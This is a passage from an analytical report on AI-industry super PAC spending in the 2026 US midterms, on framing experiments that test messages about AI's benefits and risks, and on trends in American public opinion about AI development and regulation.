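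Public First Action does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million in February 2026 and $40 million in total. Journalists often call the committees "Anthropic-backed", but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company stipulated that its money not be used for elections. This restriction may make little difference, because a large gift for public education lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC.

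Carson told CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), that powerful models have "a lot of benefits" and "a lot of dangers", so companies can't simply release them without any government concern.

Guardrails Alliance is smaller and less closely connected to the industry's leaders. Democratic organisers launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers. It wants strict safety rules and workers' rights, and opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It had less than $400,000 at the end of June.

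Estimates of total spending differ. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The larger figures probably include state races and spending that the tracker left out.

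### Policy statements and advertisements

In their policy statements, the two networks disagree more about who should regulate AI than about how fast companies should develop it. Leading the Future's leaders favour rapid development, which they defend as necessary for the economy and the race with China, but they most often call for one national framework. They even supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it. Carson accepts that Congress could override state laws if it passed comprehensive rules.

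Much of the advertising did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to advertise on issues such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that advertisements from both networks often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most advertisements by these committees did not mention it.

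Ten messages that journalists have quoted or described give an idea of the subjects.

| Message | Who paid | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| For Chris Gober, Texas Republican | American Mission | Loyalty to Trump; investment in technology to beat China |
| For Ben McAdams, Utah Democrat | Think Big | Opposition to Trump's movement |
| First advertisement against Alex Bores, New York Democrat | Think Big | A patchwork of state rules on AI |
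| Later advertisements against Bores | Think Big | Deportations, and his former job at the software company Palantir |
| For Carlos De La Cruz, Texas Republican | Defending Our Values PAC | Support for Trump |
| For Colin Allred, Texas Democrat | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Criticism of Trump |
| For Celeste Maloy, Utah Republican | One of the two networks | Praise from Trump |
| For Val Hoyle, Oregon Democrat | One of the two networks | Standing up to drug companies; local jobs |
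| Instagram post by a lifestyle influencer | Build American AI | American leadership and jobs |
| Sample script for influencers | Build American AI | China, personal data and jobs |

None of the ten, as quoted or described, presents a medical, scientific or defensive use of AI as a reason to support anyone or anything. At least three mention jobs, two mention China and one concerns state laws. Six have nothing to do with AI policy. The one that comes closest to medicine praises Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although those companies would have to test and sell many of the drugs developed with AI.

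The sample is small, and journalists tend to pick striking examples. They also quoted only a line or two from some advertisements, which may have mentioned medicine elsewhere. Even so, Leading the Future's stated strategy makes it unlikely that cures were a main message. A fuller count could use *AI Super PACs* (2026), a public library of advertisements from ten committees kept by the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry.

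Build American AI's messages were the most openly about AI. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes an Instagram post in which an influencer told 1.4 million followers that AI "lets me focus on what matters most". The benefit she described was a convenience she already enjoyed. In a script that WIRED (2026) obtained, the speaker warns that if China won, it could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

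Another influencer campaign is hard to reconcile with that warning. The Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, found that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably taken money to promote pro-industry articles, some of which defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that one of the posts was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, while other campaigns had links to a different group.

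The committees' silence about cures doesn't show that voters would have rejected the argument. Strategists who thought AI was unpopular had reason to avoid the subject, including its most attractive uses. Fairshake had also won races in 2024 without talking about cryptocurrency.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and wanted a stricter version than the one Hochul signed. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reports that all the super PACs on his side spent a total of $19 million.

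Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. WYSU (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law, and he afterwards promised to pursue the same regulation of AI. People who voted for him over Bores were therefore still voting for a supporter of regulation, and Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

The attack may have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025) writes in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that the attention raised his profile. So although he lost, it isn't clear that he would have done better if the industry had ignored him.

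The campaign may have been aimed mainly at politicians rather than Manhattan's voters. An analysis on the website LessWrong, cited in the newsletter *The Influence Machine*, said Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of Bores. The analysis relied on unnamed policy contacts, who said that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions. If that is true, $8 million spent in one district could influence politicians in many others. But the campaign also provoked a reaction. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

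### The elections of November 2026

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates in close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table lists some of the exceptions, along with three winners the networks supported.

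| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from two committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| House, Montana 1st | More than $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from American Mission; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| House, North Carolina 1st | More than $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from American Mission | Lost |
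| House, Florida 25th | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Won |
| House, Colorado 8th | Support for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), an architect of Colorado's AI law, from Public First | Won |
| House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (Democrat), author of SB 1047 | Won |

Graham's defeat was the biggest surprise, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned on protecting children online. This suggests that being seen as friendly to the industry did not help Graham. But Democrats did well across the country that night, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a national climate strongly unfavourable to Republicans, so Graham might have lost even without a dispute about data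 centres.

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported had won, with two races undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These figures are very weak evidence of which network persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future chose so many safe seats. If each of its candidates had started with an 85 percent chance of winning, about 41 would have won even if its advertisements had no effect.

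### Evidence that voters had accepted the argument

Votes for a candidate aren't evidence that voters accept an argument the campaign never made to them. If a Texan voted for Gober after hearing that he was loyal to Trump, the vote isn't evidence of whether that person expects AI to cure cancer, wants new models sooner or would abolish state rules. The money may still have worked, since an advertisement on any subject can make a little-known candidate familiar. In a Montana Republican primary, a candidate lost by 30 points after a committee spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

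Winning candidates may also disagree with the groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of the group's main beneficiaries, accepts that AI could bring medical benefits but still wants federal guardrails. "AI could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids," he said after the election.

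Votes in the new Congress will give better evidence of the money's effect on legislators, particularly if those who received help support pre-emption more often than similar members who didn't, but the donors may have picked people who already agreed with them. Legislators might also vote with the industry because they fear an expensive campaign against them, whatever voters think. Leading the Future doesn't need a majority to block a bill. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt hinted at this when he pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

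A committee could test the effect on voters by sending advertisements about AI's medical benefits to randomly chosen households and none to others, then surveying both groups some weeks later. Unlike a survey experiment, this would test the message amid the competing claims of a real campaign. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise of two percentage points in support for a policy takes about 10,000 people in each group if opinion is evenly divided. The survey would also need separate questions about using AI, developing it, developing it faster and regulating it less.

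## What experiments show about benefit messages

The campaign committees of 2026 hardly tried the medical argument on voters, but researchers have tested similar messages in surveys. In a framing experiment, they give randomly assigned groups different descriptions of AI and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the groups' answers is probably due to the message. An ordinary poll can't show that a message changed people's views, because people who already like AI may be more willing to believe in its benefits.

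### A benefits article and a risks article

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen came closest to testing the argument from benefits. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans, with funding from Georgia State University. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words that described AI's benefits, including better diagnosis and personalised treatment, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety, and teaching tailored to each student. A second group read about its risks in the same areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

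The benefits article raised support for developing AI further by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted that it would also lower support for federal regulation, but found no significant drop. The risks article lowered support for development by 0.67 points and raised support for regulation by 0.21.

The researchers did not ask how fast companies should develop AI. Their closest question was whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Following this rule would require a company to release new models much more slowly. The benefits article had no clear effect on agreement with the rule, while the risks article raised agreement by 0.31 points.

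A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a small effect. The p-values for the other results imply a standard error of about 0.08 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only falls in support for regulation of about 0.2 points or more. It would probably have missed a fall of 0.1 points.

The size of the effect on support for development is also less certain than its direction. Palm and her colleagues report the same two effects and two p-values for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Four matching numbers suggest a copying error, though they could be a coincidence.

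The groups may not have been fully comparable either. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group faced no such test. The remaining readers may have been more patient than the control group, or more interested in AI. The benefits article also covered work, policing and schools as well as health, so nobody can tell how much of its effect came from the health content.

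An earlier experiment used much shorter messages, closer to the length of an advertisement. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people a sentence about AI improving lives and solving many of the world's problems, and others a sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity. The first group supported AI more than the second. But according to Palm and her colleagues, support for developing AI was 59 percent after the positive sentence, 55 percent after the negative one and 58 percent with neither, so the positive sentence raised support by only about one point. Pictures of home robots or menacing film robots had no effect by themselves.

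### AI that saves energy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a message about a narrower benefit on 2,142 Americans. A grant from a Canadian public research council supported the study. Some participants read that AI can save energy, mainly by making buildings more efficient, while others read about the large amounts of electricity it consumes. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference to most results. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

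The positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.5 points and support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI by 15.4 points. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by only 4.2 points. That drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, even with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass when researchers have predicted the direction correctly.

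In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless report that positive messages lowered support for regulation. The best evidence comes from the journalist's version, which lowered support by 6.0 points and did pass the one-sided test. But even if the fall is real, the average reader still clearly favoured regulation, since the control group averaged about 41.7 and the fall was 4.2 points.

The subsidy probably gained so much support because it would pay for the kind of technology people had just read about. If so, an advertisement about AI finding a cancer drug might substantially increase support for public funding of such research but add very little support for a bill to weaken audits of frontier models.

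### Whether people treat AI as one technology

Commentators who cite heart-attack detectors in a case against slowing frontier models rely on people treating the two as the same thing. An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues offers some evidence that people do. After reading about AI that saves energy in buildings, respondents said they were 8.0 points more likely to pay for a premium chatbot subscription. Chatbots don't control buildings' heating, so respondents seem to have transferred their approval from one kind of AI to another.

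Other results from the same experiment make this less certain. The positive text didn't make people expect to use AI more, or significantly improve their view of what AI would do for their own lives, their work or humanity. The text about electricity use did affect wider attitudes, lowering expected use of AI by 9.3 points and the rating of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5. Bad news may affect wider attitudes more easily than good news, but the comparison is unfair because the negative text was about AI in general and the positive one was mostly about buildings.

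O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found further signs that people group different uses of AI together. In spring 2021 they asked American adults about six uses, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Public support for using and governing AI was largely similar across the six, though people did make some distinctions, such as wanting more government regulation of autonomous weapons. A comparison group of 425 master's students, most of whom worked in technical jobs, distinguished much more sharply between the uses.

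If people don't distinguish between medical AI and frontier models, medical successes could improve the reputation of frontier models, and alarm about frontier models could hurt medical AI. A developer that wants hospitals to trust its products might therefore benefit from explaining the difference, while a lobbyist for frontier development might benefit from leaving it unclear.

### Why people can expect benefits and still want rules

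The same survey may explain why good news about AI does so little to opinions on regulation. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues asked 3,524 adults whether AI would benefit them and society. They also asked whether people should use AI, whether somebody should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly some attitudes predict others. In simplified form, each equation for support is:

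support = a × expected benefit + b × cultural values + c × personal characteristics

The cultural values were individualism, belief in equality, general aversion to risk, and distrust of technology. Personal characteristics included age, income, and politics. Expected benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, but it predicted support for careful management and government regulation much less strongly.

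Cultural values mattered more for explaining support for regulation than support for use. Leaving them out of the model reduced the explained variation in support for regulation from 20 percent to 8 percent, but in support for use only from 47 percent to 46 percent.

Some groups' views on regulation didn't fit a simple argument from benefits. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on using it, yet they were also less keen on government regulation. People in cities and people with higher incomes expected more benefit for themselves and wanted more regulation.

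This makes sense if people see rules as part of what makes a useful technology safe to rely on. A frequent flyer has more reason than most people to want aircraft inspected. Opinions about regulation also depend on whether people trust the government to regulate well, and a story about a new drug gives them no information about that.

The survey can't prove that expecting benefits causes support for use. The researchers assumed that it does, but people who enjoy using AI may come to believe in its benefits afterwards. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Still, the two later experiments are consistent with its findings. In both, a positive message had a larger and clearer effect on support for AI, or for a particular use of it, than on support for rules.

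### An optimistic politician

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested statements by a fictitious politician on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the work. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third combined the two, and none of the three was mainly about medicine.

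In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the combined statement raised it by 4.0. The combined result matters for the argument from benefits because people in a real debate usually hear about both benefits and harms.

People also chose from a list of specific policies. The optimistic statement increased support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, but it did not reduce support for stronger regulation or for breaking up large technology companies. All three statements seem to have raised support for such measures slightly, though the evidence is borderline. A person may therefore say that politicians should not intervene and still choose a rule from a list.

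Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 points, mostly by making people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition. It didn't greatly increase support for the optimistic one. The drop in willingness could be enough for a company that wants to prevent a law, because a bill can fail when too few people push for it.

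To make the three experiments comparable, the table gives each effect as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. A yes-or-no question counts as a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people were asked about | Experiment | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on health, jobs and other areas | Palm and colleagues | +6.7 | −13.3 |
| Developing AI further | Palm and colleagues | +4.0 | −11.2 |
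| Importance of federal regulation | Palm and colleagues | No significant change | +3.5 |
| AI's effect on the environment | Brodeur and colleagues | +10.3 | −14.7 |
| Subsidy for AI heating and cooling | Brodeur and colleagues | +7.7 | −3.1 |
| Environmental rules for AI companies | Brodeur and colleagues | −2.1, not significant | +2.7 |
| Whether politicians should intervene | Battiston and colleagues | −2.6 | +6.7 |

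Negative messages had larger effects in every row except the one about the subsidy. People may respond more to danger than to opportunity, or the writers may have produced more persuasive negative texts. Only a test with several versions of each message could separate these explanations.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these effects come from answers people gave minutes after reading a single text. The exception is Battiston and colleagues, who surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention.

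This is fairly good evidence that the effect of the pessimistic statement faded, but weak evidence about whether the effect of the optimistic one did. If the follow-up groups were of equal size, each had about 750 people, and the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about seven points. They would probably have missed the optimistic statement's original 2.6-point effect even if none of it had faded.

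A campaign can repeat its message for months, which might make the effect larger or more lasting. But people in this experiment had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and hardly anyone watches a political advertisement that carefully.

The way people encounter a message matters too. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. People who read an article presenting AI as progress rather than risk trusted AI more. The same framing raised trust only indirectly when people talked to a chatbot, by making them less afraid. As more people use AI themselves, articles about its promise may have less influence on their views of it.

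### Which claims people believe

For advocates, the evidence so far favours modest promises, such as better cancer screening, over huge ones, such as the end of disease. Most of this evidence comes from polls and focus groups rather than experiments.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reports a survey in which Americans rated statements in favour of AI. Only 18 percent disagreed with a statement predicting that faster scientific progress would enormously improve quality of life. Statements about technical advances drew more support than ones that treated AI as a basic value of civilisation, as Marc Andreessen does. The institute concluded that Americans feel no moral duty to advance AI but may be excited about its limited scientific uses. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder would therefore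 probably persuade fewer people than a plain account of a useful discovery.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In the survey, 83 percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, but only 58 percent said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop AI that far exceeds them. The two questions described different benefits and different kinds of AI, so people may have been reacting to the more powerful AI rather than doubting the larger promise.

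Focus groups give a more direct reason to think that people doubt claims about AI's benefits. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative and liberal men and women who heard scripts about AI in July and August. Participants turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about each claim as they heard it. They did not believe many of the claims about rapidly improving health and longevity in a script written to represent techno-optimists.

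Engagious doesn't name a sponsor. It was looking for messages that would increase support for safety rules, and the AI industry might have written a better optimistic script. The participants weren't a random sample and there was no control group, so the test can suggest why a message fails but can't measure how many people it would persuade.

The same groups responded strongly to a real event, the attack on Hugging Face. Conservatives had doubted warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but people who heard about the attack found the danger much more plausible. A cured patient might similarly persuade people more than an executive's forecast of cures. If so, the argument from benefits could become more effective once an AI-designed drug reaches the market.

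Nonprofits and campaigners have published much of the research on messages about AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and they want the public to press for stronger rules. In their tests, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about human extinction had the least.

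These results matter for testing the argument from benefits because voters are more likely to weigh a cancer cure against worries about their children's chatbots or their own jobs than against the risk of extinction, the usual comparison in philosophy. Companies and their campaign committees presumably test their own messages but have little reason to publish the results, so the public evidence may leave out the most effective messages.

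### Choosing between innovation and safety

In a framing experiment, people can become more favourable to AI without giving up anything else they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead made people choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. In December 2025, they showed pairs of these proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal prioritised either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. They combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices, a method called a conjoint experiment.

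After reading a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, people chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that prioritized innovation. This gap was about four times the gap for either of the other features of the proposals. People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, though in China the difference wasn't statistically significant.

But Lundgren and Tallberg's accounts were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not medicine, and "innovation" is a much less personal benefit than a treatment for a relative's disease. The proposals also differed only in the kind of regulation, so nobody could choose to have none. The experiment shows what people want regulation to achieve, but not how long they would wait for a cure.

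Pollsters have offered voters similar choices, but with less control than experiments over what caused the answers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 69 percent of likely American voters preferred a focus on safety review and 19 percent preferred a focus on AI's opportunities. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Pollsters have tested regulation against the argument about racing China, which opponents of pacing used far more often in 2026 than the argument about cures.

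Poll results can change a great deal depending on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of respondents would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no special rules for AI, but only 38 percent would if the alternative was one with safety rules and protections for workers. A poll that offers only a pause or no regulation at all could therefore exaggerate support for a pause. If the only choices are a pause or a cure for cancer, the poll could understate that support, because it leaves out the possibility of finding the cure with existing models.

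The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to measuring views on cures and delay together. In it, 83 percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Given the size of those two groups, more than half of all respondents must have held both views. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies had proved the technology safe.

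The respondents may be willing to wait for cures, but their answers don't establish this. Nobody told them that slow development might delay a treatment, or by how long. Some may have thought that cures would arrive just as soon with slower development, while others may have cared more about safety than about the years lost. These groups would respond differently to evidence that a delay leads to deaths.

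### An experiment on cures and delay

No published experiment seems to make people choose between getting cures sooner and lowering the risk of catastrophe. Visitors to a personal website, *Should we build ASI*, can weigh a 90 percent chance of a world without disease against a 10 percent chance of human extinction. But, like Bostrom's simplest case, the choice leaves out the option to wait.

A better experiment would describe a delay to frontier development and vary the details at random.

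| What would vary | Possible versions | What the answers would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message before the choice | None; future cures; future cures with a reply from the other side | Whether the argument works, and whether it survives opposition |
| Length of the delay | Six months; one year; five years | Whether people object to any delay or only to a long one |
| Deaths caused by the delay | None; 620,000; 6.2 million | How much the medical cost matters |
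| Fall in the risk of extinction | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point | How much safety people want in return |
| Information about existing tools | None; hospitals keep all current AI | Whether people had assumed they would lose those tools |
| Medical exemption | None; approved medical research may continue | Whether people care about cures or about AI in general |

Researchers could compare the answers with the break-even risk reduction for a one-year pause, about 0.08 percentage points in the basic example. If most people accepted the pause for a 0.01-point reduction in risk, they would be giving more weight to safety than a simple count of lives does. If they refused it even for a one-point reduction, they would be giving more weight to speed, or they might not believe the figures.

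Small probabilities would be a practical difficulty, since many people respond similarly to 0.01 percent and 0.1 percent. The researchers could write these as 1 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000, and check first that people understood the difference.

Telling participants that a pause would leave existing tools in place would test whether they group different AI technologies together. Suppose a message about cures makes people oppose a pause, but the effect disappears once they learn that hospitals would keep their present systems. The message would have worked mainly because people misunderstood what a pause would stop. If the effect remained, people would be objecting to the loss of future models, which is the real downside of a pause.

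Experiments on benefit messages can reuse some material from existing studies. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people arguments for and against each AI policy before asking their opinion, which is a good model for testing a benefit message alongside a reply. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of military AI in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, because someone can expect a great deal of both.

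Existing questions about speed would need some changes. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a choice between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its rate, slowing it down and pausing indefinitely. Those options are useful, but the question is about how to handle AI's risks, which might lead people towards caution. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has a scale for slowing AI development, but two of its three statements are about government regulation. Someone who wants slower development but distrusts the government would get a middling score.

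The experiment would also have to be large. By the standard formula, detecting an effect one-tenth as large as the usual variation between people takes about 1,600 people in each group. If only about a quarter of participants answered again two months later, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, each group would have to start with around 6,000. The three message groups would then need about 18,000 people, not many more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

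## Public opinion as AI use has spread

Experiments measure the effect of one message within minutes, but some supporters of AI have hoped that public opinion would shift more gradually. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), the centre's director, Daniel Castro, looked forward to people using AI more, experiencing its benefits and finding that their worst fears had not come true. Then, he said, "hopefully public support will follow." The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from technology companies and generally favours light regulation.

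Americans now use AI far more than they did then. Surveys that repeat the same question can show whether opinion moved as Castro hoped, but not why.

### Rising use and level concern

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Each year it asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) with figures on ChatGPT from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

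| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concern about AI jumped in ChatGPT's first year and then hardly changed, while the share of adults using it more than doubled. The most recent change in use is less certain than the earlier ones, because Pew asked through 2025 whether people had ever used ChatGPT and in 2026 whether they ever use it. There is no sign here that wider use made people more enthusiastic, nor did it make the public as a whole more worried after 2023.

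The average has held steady, but opinion within age groups has changed considerably. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were mainly concerned fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. This is the Pew data's best support for Castro's hope, but the share who were mainly excited rose only from 7 to 8 percent, so most of the change was towards mixed feelings. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 to 55 percent and excitement fell from 17 to 11 percent.

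Those young adults are also the most likely to use chatbots. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports that 66 percent of them do, compared with 23 percent of people aged 65 and over. This doesn't prove that using chatbots makes people anxious. Many people under 30 are looking for their first good job, and 73 percent of that age group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent in 2024.

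Quinnipiac University asked a different question and found that opinion had worsened more clearly. In 2025, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55 percent, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), although the share using AI to research topics had risen from 37 to 51 percent. The share expecting more harm than good was 53 percent in September 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

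Some polls, however, suggest that opinion of AI has improved. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of people who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. But people often misremember what they used to think, and the Axios Harris figures don't show how many others had become more negative.

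Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. Only 9 percent gave the positive answer in Gallup's 2026 survey, and the same share did in Pew's. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because such samples can badly misrepresent the public.

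### Use, development, speed and regulation

Pew's yearly question is about the use of AI. Pollsters have repeated few questions about the other three attitudes in the same words.

| Attitude | Recent answers from Americans | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| For using AI | 9% more excited than concerned; 52% more concerned | Level since 2023 |
| For developing AI | 61% support research involving AI; 19% oppose it | No repeated figures |
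| For greater speed | 2% say AI is advancing too slowly; 63% say too quickly | No repeated figures |
| For less regulation | 12% want less; 66% want more | Share wanting more rose 6 points in ten months |

The figures on development come from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, a related research foundation and institute, and the John Templeton Foundation funded the survey. Support for research does not necessarily mean support for frontier development, especially since the survey's introduction mentioned medical research as one use of AI.

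Eom and colleagues also tested a claim close to the cost-of-delay argument, that "given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence". About 36 percent agreed, 34 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 27 percent agreed that humanity has a "moral obligation" to take advantage of AI, while 44 percent disagreed. Neither question mentioned a delay, and someone who thinks it would be irresponsible never to create AI could still accept waiting a year for it.

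The speed figures are from Pew's February 2026 survey, in which another 19 percent thought the pace was about right. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The two polls worded the question differently, so the one-point difference isn't a trend.

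Quinnipiac asked in September what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The two remaining options together drew at most 23 percent. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for developers "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed them. This wording is useful because it includes a drawback of the standards, though not a medical one.

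The finding most favourable to faster development comes from ITIF (2024), which reports that 43 percent of Americans preferred staying at the technological frontier, while 35 percent preferred developing AI responsibly even if that let countries such as China take the lead. This is evidence that fear of losing to China can outweigh caution for many people, but it reveals little about how they weigh possible cures. Later polls offered different choices, so it is unclear whether the preference has since weakened.

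Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows increased support for more regulation. Navigator is a polling project aligned with the Democrats, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61 percent) as well as Democrats (74 percent). In Pew's 2026 survey, however, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry.

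### Optimists and regulation in the Annenberg survey

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 about what they expected from AI and what they thought of its regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, 42 percent expected a negative one, and 32 percent expected good and bad in equal measure.

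Sixty-five percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 percent said "about the right amount" and 8 percent said "too much". People who expected more from AI were less likely to say "too little", but some people at every level of expectation did.

| Expected effect on the United States | Government has done too little |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
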